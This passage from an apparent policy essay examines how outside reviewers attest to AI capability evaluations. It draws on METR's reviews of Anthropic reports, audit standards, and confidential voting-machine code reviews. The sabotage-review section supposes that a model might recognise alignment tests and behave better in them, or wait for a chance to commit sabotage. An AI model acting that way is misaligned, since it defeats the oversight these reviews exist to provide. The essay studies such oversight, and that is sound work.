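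The case that the criteria are already good enough starts from the narrow claim that this version of the model had a pass rate of 41% under this protocol and with these prompts. The standard allows criteria designed for a single engagement, provided they don't mislead the users. The developer's scoring rules could serve as these criteria if they are precise enough for two competent biologists to agree on nearly every grade. A reviewer could then check the grades, the arithmetic, the treatment of refusals and the date on which the developer fixed its threshold, even if the field hasn't agreed on how to measure danger.

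The case against is that hardly anyone needs the narrow claim. Users want to know whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen, and a low score from a careless prompt is weak evidence about that. A pass rate published without describing the elicitation may even fail the standard's completeness test, because it omits information that would change users' decisions. The criteria for the broader claim are not reliable either, because two expert teams could make different, defensible choices about prompts, tools and computing time and get results on opposite sides of 50%. The developer also usually chooses the criteria, and the IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if users helped choose them.

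Each argument is right about the claim it addresses. Reasonable assurance is feasible now for the narrow claim, if the developer publishes its scoring rules and describes its elicitation, and if the attestation states prominently that it does not cover the model's full ability. The standard would not yet support either limited or reasonable assurance for the claim that the model is below a dangerous level of capability. This is a problem because, under the same standard, users need more assurance when an error would have worse consequences, and sometimes only reasonable assurance is enough. An error about a model's ability to help with pathogens must be among those with the worst consequences.

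The standard permits a reviewer to give separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on different aspects of a claim. For the biology test, a reviewer could give reasonable assurance on the grading and the arithmetic, then report its work on elicitation as findings alone, listing the prompts, tools and computing time it tried and the highest score it reached. If the developer's prompts gave 41% and the reviewer's best attempt gave 46%, readers would learn that the model could score higher than the published figure, and that one outside team had closed more than half the gap between that figure and the threshold.

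## What have attestations about AI evaluations promised so far?

METR has written many of the public statements about confidential reviews of AI models, and it uses neither of the accountants' formulas. It usually explains its disagreements at length and then gives its view of the developer's conclusion. Readers learn more from this than from "nothing has come to our attention", but it is easier to misquote, because METR can accept a developer's conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, as it did in May 2026.

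### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up the development of something dangerous, including more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show that it was unable to do those jobs. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees instead.

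METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

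Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. After following up with those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that AI progress could speed up enormously even without full automation, if AI ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

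METR wrote that, based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

"METR agrees that the risk is very low" and "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate" would therefore both be true, but readers would assume from the first that Anthropic had made its case and from the second that the model might be dangerous. Both summaries also omit METR's reliance on months of public use, which had not happened when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If Anthropic ran the same survey on an unreleased model, METR would have no such record to rely on, and by its own reasoning it would probably disagree unless it got much more information.

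METR rated five claims from the report in a table, with separate ratings for the rigour of the argument, the clarity of the evidence and METR's own agreement. It agreed with four of the claims. It was uncertain about the fifth, that a model can be considered low-risk because it cannot fully automate research. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's argument even though this claim was a step in it.

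The review has two versions, and METR recommends the original, which lists the miscounted employee as a significant issue. The updated version reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, because it gives Anthropic credit for a correction to the count that METR was still expecting.

### The sabotage review of Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It saw the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better in them. Those tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, and METR suspected they had missed more.

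METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is stronger in the May review, because if Opus 4.6 could replace researchers, somebody would probably have noticed and had every reason to publicise it. But a model waiting for a good opportunity to commit sabotage would look harmless in its first few weeks, so METR was right to use this evidence only as extra support here. Readers can't tell how much lower METR's confidence would have been without it.

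### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

In its October 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic, METR produced its own estimate instead of checking the company's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at roughly two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It published its findings on 5 November.

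The headline was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR's claim was narrower. It used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline and covered only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

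METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. His model makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI, and compute means computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has good reason to buy more computing power. When labour and compute both double, progress doubles too, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms). METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is different from the experimental compute in Tadepalli's model. Part of the dispute is about how to assign credit, since if AI is the reason Anthropic bought the extra computing power, the resulting progress could be credited to either AI or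 compute.

Readers have also drawn conclusions that METR did not. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress if overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's public report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text. She may well be right, but METR's "about twice" measures something different from the policy's threshold. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, not overall capabilities, and its baseline is a period of about 19 months, which may not have had the fastest sustained rate.

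Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, so it doesn't necessarily point to a faster pace.

### What METR saw and did not see

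One of the most useful results of METR's access was a check on Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but only someone who had read the private version could have known how close the estimate was to two.

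The access also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. This safeguard is reasonable, though taking anyone with a live job offer off the team would be cleaner.

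The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December, but wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason was that publication could help other AI developers, which is a much weaker reason for refusing a committee that offers to keep the report secret.

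### Four levels of trust in the developer

METR's reviews vary in how much they depend on what the developer chose to tell METR. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 measure this dependence directly, which neither of the accountants' two levels does.

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the developer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily, and the auditor can speak mainly about one system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
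| AAL-2 | Less on its statements, with more non-public information and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | So little that the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably falls between the first two levels. METR had far more internal data than a reviewer who reads a finished report, but it depended on Anthropic to supply that data and could not insist on the check that Anthropic dropped.

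Limited and reasonable assurance describe how much evidence a reviewer has gathered for a particular claim. In the 200-task biology test, a reviewer could regrade all 2,000 transcripts and have excellent evidence about the grading. But if it took the developer's word for which model had produced them, a developer that had substituted a weaker model would still pass. Financial auditors look out for fraud, but they too normally accept documents as genuine unless something suggests otherwise, so even reasonable assurance falls well short of AAL-4.

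An attestation should therefore give both. "Reasonable assurance at AAL-1" would mean that the reviewer had checked the figure thoroughly, but that someone determined to cheat might still have fooled the reviewer.

### What European platform auditors have to conclude

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves auditors much less freedom over wording. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the European Commission's rules require the auditor to reach reasonable assurance. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

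Suppose the auditor is checking whether a platform lets users appeal when it deletes their posts. The opinion would be positive if the appeals system met the Act's requirements, positive with comments if it met them but the auditor wanted improvements such as clearer notices to users, and negative if the platform ignored most appeals. An auditor who gives anything less than a positive opinion must recommend what to change and by when, and one who could not examine something must explain why.

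METR's May review would fit poorly into these three categories. "Positive with comments" is the closest, but it would suggest that Anthropic's report was adequate and needed only minor changes. The categories work better for a legal duty, which a company has either met or not, than for an argument with the right conclusion but poor reasoning.

The Act handles redactions better than METR's contracts do. A platform may remove confidential information from the public report, and details that would weaken its security or harm its users. But it must send the complete report to its national regulator and the Commission, and explain what it removed. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator would already have the evidence Byrne is asking for.

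Requiring reasonable assurance does not make it achievable, though. The Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about which measures are effective. If legislators copied this approach for dangerous AI capabilities, auditors would give confident opinions long before the field had agreed on what to measure.

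### What STREAM asks when a report leaves something out

For chemical and biological tests, the STREAM reporting standard offers a more modest starting point. McCaslin and colleagues want a third party's attestation to stand in for hazardous details. They flag several criteria where a developer is especially likely to need one, and they let developers use attestations elsewhere if they reasonably believe that publication would harm the public interest. This reasoning covers a recipe for a pathogen much better than it covers a trade secret. (Four of the paper's eight authors work at METR or SecureBio, which would be natural choices to write the attestations.)

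Most of the other criteria cover harmless details. Besides basic facts such as the number of tasks and the version of the model, the developer of the biology test would state:

- whether anyone had compared the automatic grader with human graders;
- which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it had committed to them in advance;
- how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what they meant.

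When a detail has to stay secret, the reviewer should tell readers what they would have learned from it. For example, if the developer withholds its sample task, the reviewer could write, "We read all 200 tasks, and about 30 of them test general knowledge more than laboratory skill." Readers would learn little from "We have seen the tasks."

### A limited assurance statement for the biology test

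METR's (2026) summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good example of how to describe evidence. It lists scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model. It also discloses that Anthropic could edit the text and that METR approved the final version.

The two drafts below are for the same invented test. Both assume that the model refused only 20 of the 2,000 attempts, and that the developer has published its scoring rules and an outline of its elicitation. Without suitable criteria, a reviewer could not give either level of assurance.

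> **Limited assurance statement, 12 March 2027**
> The developer reports that version 3.1 of its model passed 41% of 2,000 attempts at 200 biology troubleshooting tasks. Between 1 and 12 March we carried out a limited check of that figure against the developer's published scoring rules, relying on the developer to tell us which model took the test. We read all the tasks and rubrics, interviewed three employees, and regraded 30 transcripts picked at random from the 1,180 failures. We agreed with every grade, but a sample this small cannot rule out a true pass rate of about 47%, and the developer's danger threshold is 50%. The developer counted 20 refusals as failures, and leaving them out would not change the rounded figure. We did not rerun the test or try any prompts of our own. The developer refused to show us the prompts it had tried and discarded. We did not need them to check the published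 figure, but without them we cannot say how hard it tried to get the best out of the model. The developer removed one sentence from this statement, which named a hazardous laboratory technique and did not matter to our conclusion. The developer paid our costs regardless of what we found. One of us worked there until 2020, but none of us owns its shares or discussed a job with it during the review. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the 41% pass rate is materially misstated. This is substantially less assurance than a full examination would give, and it does not mean that the model is safe. This statement lapses on 12 September 2027, or as soon as the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

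The refusal in this draft does not affect the conclusion, because the discarded prompts have no bearing on whether the chosen prompts scored 41%. If the developer had refused to share the failed transcripts, the reviewer could not have written the sentence beginning "Nothing has come to our attention".

### A reasonable assurance statement for the same test

> **Reasonable assurance statement, 30 April 2027**
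>
> The developer reports that version 3.1 of its model passed 41% of 2,000 attempts at 200 biology troubleshooting tasks. Between 1 March and 30 April we examined that figure against the developer's published scoring rules. We saw the whole protocol, all 2,000 transcripts and the computing logs. The protocol, including the 50% danger threshold, matched a hash the developer published before the test. We found no missing runs, and we tested the controls over who could edit the transcripts. Two biologists regraded 300 of the failures and 100 of the passes, picked at random, and found no errors. With 95% confidence, wrongly failed transcripts could raise the true pass rate to about 42% at most. The developer counted 20 refusals as failures, but leaving them out would not change the rounded figure. We reran each task ten times on the developer's premises, confirmed that we were using the model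 preserved from the original test, and got 42%, a difference that chance can easily explain. The developer refused to let us fine-tune the model, so we cannot say what it could do after further training. The developer also removed four prompts that get past its safeguards. We have marked each cut, and none mattered to our conclusion. A government institute holds the full text. An industry fund chose and paid us. None of us has worked for the developer, owns its shares or discussed a job with it during the review. In our opinion, the 41% pass rate is fairly stated in all material respects. We give no opinion on whether the model is below a dangerous level of capability. Separately, we scored 46% on the developer's 200 tasks with prompts we had developed on practice tasks, though we give no assurance on that finding. A more skilled team might score higher. This statement lapses on 30 October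 2027, or as soon as the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

The attestation has a lapse date because people will use it to judge the product in front of them, which may have new tools or better prompts within months, even though version 3.1's 41% score on that test won't change. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to expire automatically when an important one fails. METR's May review similarly limited its conclusions, but by model instead of by date. They cover Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, and expressly exclude Claude Mythos Preview. Six months is a guess at how long outsiders take to find noticeably better ways of using a model, and a reviewer whose own prompts had already raised the score by five points might sensibly choose three months.

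## What happened when voting-machine code was reviewed under nondisclosure agreements?

Confidential reviews of AI evaluations are too recent to show how well reviewers' conclusions hold up, but reviews of American voting machines have a longer record. Since 2003, outside experts have examined the machines' secret software for governors, election officials and courts, mostly under nondisclosure agreements. The public can now read much of what they found.

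### Secret code and the laboratories that certified it

Private vendors make most American voting machines and have generally treated the source code as a trade secret. Some also required secrecy in their terms of sale. In 2008 Sequoia Voting Systems objected that handing over a New Jersey county's machines for outside analysis would breach the county's licence. According to eWeek's *Court Muddies Sequoia E-voting Evaluation*, Sequoia also said it routinely gave its code to accredited laboratories and state governments under protective agreements.

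Vendors paid the laboratories that checked each system against federal standards. Voters could learn that a machine had passed, but not how thoroughly the laboratory had examined it, and sometimes the examination was cursory. *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006) reviewed part of the code of two Diebold machines for California, partly because the laboratories had never thoroughly tested the machines' small programs, called AccuBasic scripts.

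Some states had their own examiners, but they may not have been free to speak. The campaign group Black Box Voting alleged in *Voting System Examiners Blocked From Disclosure?* that vendors' nondisclosure agreements had stopped examiners in several states from telling the public about flaws. The group relied at least partly on second-hand reports.

Election Updates describes a 2006 proposal by the researcher Joseph Lorenzo Hall that vendors disclose all their code to qualified individuals, which would improve the technology with less risk than making the code public. A vendor can also make its code public, as VotingWorks does with its open-source voting system. Votebeat (2025) reports that VotingWorks had submitted its equipment for federal certification.

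### From a leak to two reviews in Maryland

The public argument over Diebold's voting-machine code began with an analysis of leaked source code. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities studied the code for one of the company's touch-screen machines and first released their results in July 2003 (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004, *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*). They found that an ordinary voter could cast unlimited votes without the machine's software detecting it. They had signed no agreement with Diebold, so they were free to publish what they found.

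Maryland was about to install Diebold machines across the state. In August, Governor Robert Ehrlich ordered a review of the machine and its code by SAIC, a large government contractor, which reported on 2 September. According to Government Technology, Ehrlich called the result "a positive independent review" and authorised the installation. But SAIC's *Risk Assessment Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System and Processes* (2003), which the public could read only in redacted form, rated the system as implemented in Maryland at high risk of compromise. Ehrlich's summary had some basis, because SAIC also thought that the state's procedures reduced many of the weaknesses Kohno and colleagues had found, but it did not convey the high-risk rating.

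A second firm, RABA Technologies, then reviewed the system for Maryland's legislature. In early 2004 reactions reproduced by VotersUnite, Diebold's president said that RABA had confirmed the accuracy and security of the company's systems, while a county councilman was "deeply troubled" by the vulnerabilities RABA described. A short verdict in the reviewer's own words at the top of each report, like an accountant's opinion, would have made it harder to summarize the findings so selectively.

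### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

In 2007 California's chief election official, Secretary of State Debra Bowen, ordered a much more thorough review. According to the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007), state law allowed her to examine any certified voting system at any time and charge the vendor. Many vendors had also agreed to this in writing when their systems were certified. If a vendor refused, Bowen could start to decertify its system, which would shut it out of the state's elections. The state had spent or set aside about $450 million to upgrade its voting equipment, so vendors had a lot to lose. The review was estimated to cost $1.8 million.

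Bowen's list contained eight systems, and the University of California examined three, from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* (2008) reports that four of the others were not due to remain in use in California after 1 January 2008, and that the fifth system's supplier missed the deadline for handing over its code. Bowen carried out her threat and withdrew approval from equipment made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S) on 3 August 2007, according to the California Secretary of State's index of the review. She conditionally approved one of the company's systems the following January, after reviewers had examined its code and attacked the machines.

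Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released* (2007) reports that 42 researchers took part. Some read the manuals and earlier test reports, some read the source code, and "red teams" tried to break into real machines. Others checked whether voters with disabilities could use the machines. Bowen set the red teams a far more demanding test than checking a machine against a list of requirements. She had them follow a federal advisory committee's resolution that called for open-ended attacks, with complete source code, documentation and working hardware. They were to consider attackers with plenty of money, or with help from the vendor's own employees.

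Every reviewer had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and so did any county official who wanted to watch. Matt Blaze, who led the team reading Sequoia's code, could not comment on the review until Bowen released his team's report. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes the team working in a secure room at Berkeley with a monitored alarm, special locks, a safe for the disk drives and no internet connection. Cleaners were not allowed in. When the team finished, it destroyed all the proprietary material.

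The team received the code on 7 June and delivered its report on 20 July. The code had more than 800,000 lines, and the team estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour. Reading it all once would therefore have taken about 8,000 hours, and eight people working 40-hour weeks had about 2,000. They worked longer hours towards the end, but still had to pick out the parts that mattered most for security.

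### A public report with a confidential annex

The Sequoia team described each weakness in its public report and kept the vendor's secrets in a confidential annex. Where the evidence for a weakness was in the code, a numbered marker in the report referred to the annex, which gave the file name, function and line.

David Wagner, who led the code and document reviews while Matt Bishop led the rest, showed that a report can leave out sensitive details with little loss to the reader. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* explains that Sequoia had invented its own method of encrypting passwords, which turned "sekret" into "sekretXYZ". Wagner substituted "XYZ" for the real letters. The example shows that the method was hopeless without helping anyone break into a machine.

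All three systems had serious flaws. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Hart's polling-place machines would accept new software from a county computer without checking that the instruction was genuine. Blaze and colleagues found that none of Sequoia's mechanisms for transmitting results or updating software had reliable protection against tampering.

On each system, malicious code could also spread from machine to machine. Wagner sets out how this would work with Diebold's:

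1. An attacker writes malicious data onto one memory card.
2. Officials load the card at county headquarters on election night, and it infects the county's machines.
3. Those machines write malicious code onto the cards for the next election, which infect every polling-place machine in the county.

What struck Blaze was the "utter banality" of most of the mistakes. He could not explain how any of the systems had survived certification.

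Bowen released the red-team reports in late July and held a public hearing on 30 July. The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems*, an activist's account, records that each vendor had 30 minutes to reply and that Diebold used about five. The source-code reports came out on 2 August. The next day, Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them on stricter conditions. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who had attacked Sequoia's machines, write that California decertified the systems. This is correct but could mislead, because counties that met the new conditions could keep using them.

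Critics called the red-team attacks unrealistic. Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007) states that the teams deliberately made no assumptions about the locks, seals and procedures counties might use to make up for weak software. Blaze replied that the attacks had succeeded because the machines' own security mechanisms didn't work. He was right about the machines, but his team had not studied county procedures either, so the review could not show how likely anyone was to steal an actual election.

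The state also controlled when each report appeared. In Gideon's *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* (2007), an activist complained on 11 September that the document reviews were still missing and that Bowen's press office didn't know when they would be released. The state eventually published them. But a reviewer who must stay silent until an official releases the report has no remedy if the official delays, even if the official is as sympathetic to the work as Bowen was.

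### Ohio and Florida

Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar study, EVEREST, that autumn. It covered Hart, Diebold (by then renamed Premier) and ES&S, whose main system the California teams had not examined. Gant News reports that two companies, SysTest Labs and MicroSolved, won contracts worth $1.8 million and that the academic teams worked as subcontractors to SysTest. The academics had about ten weeks and did most of the work at their own institutions.

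The Ohio reviewers finished on 7 December 2007, and Brunner published the results a week later. The academics' report, the Ohio Secretary of State's *EVEREST Evaluation and Validation of Election-Related Equipment Standards and Testing* (2007), came out under the state's public records law. MicroSolved (2007) spent less than two weeks attacking the machines and marked its technical report confidential, though a redacted version is public. Brunner announced that the systems had "critical security failures". According to The Brad Blog's *'CRITICAL SECURITY FAILURES' LEADS OHIO SEC. OF STATE TO RECOMMEND BAN*, she wanted to ban touch-screen machines and the scanners that read paper ballots at polling places. This was only a recommendation, whereas Bowen had been able to act within a day of the last code report.

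Florida's best-known review reached a more favourable conclusion. In November 2006, about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County recorded no vote in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. The losing side sued and asked for the source code. Techdirt's *How Can You Test An E-Voting Machine For Malfunctions* (2007) reports that the judge refused the request without more evidence that the machines had malfunctioned. The plaintiffs wanted the code largely to look for such evidence.

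Meanwhile, the state arranged its own review. In February 2007, a team led by Florida State University reported finding security flaws in the ES&S machines but no software fault that would explain the missing votes. The team may well have been right, since many later analysts blamed a confusing screen layout. But the people with the strongest reason to look for a mistake in its reasoning could not examine the code, so the finding did less to settle the dispute than it might have.

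Florida also used annexes. In May 2007 it commissioned a separate review of Diebold's software for certification, and Florida State University's *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software* has an appendix headed "Proprietary Issues".

### A court order in New Jersey

New Jersey's review came out of a lawsuit against paperless voting machines. In 2008 Judge Linda Feinberg ordered the state to give the plaintiffs' experts Sequoia machines and their source code. According to LAist, a protective order let the experts examine the machines at state police headquarters but barred them from disclosing their findings to the public. Andrew Appel, the Princeton computer scientist who led the team, explains in Freedom to Tinker's *Judge Suppresses Report on Voting Machine Security* (2008) how those terms changed. The experts refused to do the work unless they could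 discuss the results in public. After weeks of legal argument, Feinberg issued an order on 20 June that protected Sequoia's trade secrets but let the team publish 30 days after delivering its report to the court.

Appel and five colleagues delivered the report on 2 September. On 24 September, after objections from Sequoia's lawyer, Feinberg told them "with great reluctance" not to release it or discuss its conclusions. Appel says the lawyer had grossly mischaracterised the report, but he couldn't prove this to the public because the order barred him from describing the report's contents. A presidential election was six weeks away, and even the state's governor could not read the report.

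In a later post, Princeton CITP reports that Sequoia had accused the team of revealing trade secrets and that the team disputed this. Feinberg allowed publication from 17 October, and Princeton CITP's *Report on the Sequioa AVC Advantage* (2008) announced the report that day. The team held back some passages until the court could decide whether they contained trade secrets. Sequoia delayed the report by about two weeks, but voters could still read it before the election. In December, Appel (2008) denied Sequoia's claim that the court had sanctioned him.

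The experts' most effective step was to settle their right to publish before they saw any code. Once they had read the code, the order would have bound them whatever they found, and they could no longer have bargained by refusing to start the review.

### Georgia's sealed report and MITRE's reply

Georgia gives outsiders few rights to inspect its voting machines. *Transparency Is the Best Policy*, a law article, points out that state law requires vendors to give source code only to the agent who certifies their systems. In September 2020, however, a federal court let the plaintiffs in another lawsuit test one of the Dominion Voting Systems touch-screen machines that nearly all Georgians who vote in person use to mark their ballots. Halderman (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, describes the terms as a protective order, strict protocols and continuous video monitoring.

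J. Alex Halderman and Auburn University's Drew Springall spent about 12 person-weeks on the machine. The worst flaw they found would let an attacker who had broken into a county's central computer send malicious software to every voting machine in the county, along with the files that tell each machine what is on the ballot. Halderman and Springall filed their report under seal on 1 July 2021.

The court released Halderman and Springall's report in stages. Dominion could see it from December 2021, and in February 2022 the court let the researchers share it with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA confirmed the vulnerabilities and published a short advisory that June. The public could not read the full report until June 2023. By then the plaintiffs, the state, Dominion and CISA had all asked for its release. Halderman and Springall had proposed its few redactions themselves, to keep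 technical details from attackers.

Some delay was justified because Dominion needed time to write a fix. Federal officials certified the new software in March 2023, but Georgia announced that it would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election. Halderman and Springall had no access to the new version, so they couldn't say whether it worked.

While the report was still sealed, Dominion hired MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, to respond to it. According to Halderman, MITRE received neither the machines nor the software, so it had to assess the attacks without testing them. It called them "operationally infeasible", on the assumption that officials strictly controlled access to Dominion's equipment. But in early 2021, election insiders in at least one Georgia county had already given outsiders access to the equipment, and copies of the software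 had spread widely.

Halderman is not a neutral judge of MITRE's reply to his work, but more than 25 other specialists asked MITRE to retract it, and CISA had tested his findings, while MITRE had not. A county official could learn from MITRE's paper how much the machines' security depended on restricting physical access. The paper was not evidence that the software was sound, but a vendor could easily present it that way.

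The machine had passed repeated tests at federally accredited laboratories. The commission that certifies voting systems replied that none of the reported flaws violated its requirements. So the laboratories may have correctly applied inadequate requirements. The compliance audits that Illinois will require of AI developers could likewise miss flaws that their requirements don't cover.

### Who could compel a review, and who could silence it

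In the four reviews whose dates are clearest, the reviewers got access and published on different terms:

| Review | What gave reviewers access | Who controlled publication | Time from finished report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Sequoia code, 2007 | The state's power to decertify | Secretary of State | 13 days |
| Ohio, academic teams, 2007 | A state commission | Secretary of State, under public records law | 7 days |
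| New Jersey, 2008 | A court order | Judge | 45 days |
| Georgia, 2021 | A court order | Judge | Nearly two years |

The vendor could not veto publication in any of these reviews. It had to persuade an official or a judge that a passage was secret, and the reviewers could argue back. OpenAI had more power over METR's reports in 2025, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish them.

Officials published findings much faster than judges did, partly because they had commissioned the reviews and wanted to know the results. But an official may also want a particular result. In Maryland, Governor Ehrlich didn't have to suppress SAIC's findings because he could describe them favourably. Courts are slower, but they can give reviewers access to a machine that the state is defending, as they did in New Jersey and Georgia.

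The contracts behind these arrangements are often hard to find. Hall, who examined agreements between vendors and election authorities in 2007, knew of no earlier in-depth study of them. The disputes show which clauses caused trouble. California could demand code because it had obtained the right to do so before it certified the machines. The New Jersey county had bought its machines under a licence that Sequoia could use to oppose an outside examination.

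A vendor may also lack the right to show reviewers code that belongs to someone else. After machines lost more than 4,000 votes in a 2004 election, North Carolina required vendors to hand over all the software running on their systems. eWeek's *States scramble to test ballot machines* reports that Diebold said it had no right to reveal other developers' code and asked a court to protect it from criminal liability. The court refused, and Diebold considered whether it could keep selling machines in the state. An AI developer whose test uses another company's tasks or software could raise the same objection, so developers should get permission to show such material to reviewers when they buy it.

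The most important clause in a nondisclosure agreement defines what is confidential. Wisconsin lets parties to a recount examine voting-machine code if they promise not to disclose proprietary information. When the presidential candidate Jill Stein sought such a review, ES&S and Dominion sued, arguing that public discussion of her reviewers' conclusions would itself disclose or misuse proprietary information. The Western Journal's *Review of Wisconsin voting machines could be made public* reports that a county judge rejected this argument. Under the vendors' reading, reviewers could have examined the code but not told anyone whether it worked. A sentence in the agreement stating that findings and opinions are not proprietary information would prevent this argument.

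AI reviewers have little of this power behind them. No American developer needs a certificate like California's to release a model, so it can turn a reviewer away without losing sales. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will carry fines, but fines threaten a company with billions in revenue much less than losing a market would.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The voting-machine reviews are good evidence that reviewers under nondisclosure agreements can find faults and make them public, but much weaker evidence about favourable conclusions, which are what most AI developers want from a reviewer.

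Blaze and colleagues estimated that a manual code review that found half of all problems would be doing very well. If a reviewer has an even chance of noticing each serious flaw, independently of the others, the chance of missing every flaw is about one in 1,000 for a voting system with ten and one in two for a system with only one. California's hurried teams could therefore expose badly written systems with near certainty, but would have been poor judges of a nearly sound one. They acknowledged this, writing that they could not say whether other vulnerabilities existed. Confidential reviewers of internet voting systems in Switzerland and New South Wales missed serious flaws that outsiders found later.

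The 200-task biology test is more like the nearly sound system, because it may be careful work with a single serious fault, such as the miscounted refusals.

Reviewers can also demonstrate a flaw in a voting machine. Bowen reserved the right to ask her reviewers to repeat their discoveries in public, and a sceptic who watched a machine change a vote would have little left to dispute. Reviewers can demonstrate some faults in an AI evaluation too, such as a miscount. But they can't demonstrate that a developer's elicitation was good enough to show the most a model could do, so that remains a matter of judgement.

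The annex method will also work for only part of an AI review. Readers of the Sequoia report did not need line numbers to understand that poll workers could change votes, and readers of a biology review don't need to see the dangerous tasks to understand a miscount. But an annex would have done little for readers of METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, because the redacted figures were much of the evidence.

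Finally, voting software stays the same for years. The California reviewers did not check that the source code they read matched the software on the counties' machines, but in principle someone could compare the two, and the result would stay valid until the next update. An AI model's capabilities may change within months, even if its developer does not modify the model. Georgia's report was still useful after nearly two years under seal because the state was still running the software it described. After the same delay, a review of an AI model would probably describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

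## What has open scrutiny found after confidential reviewers had finished?

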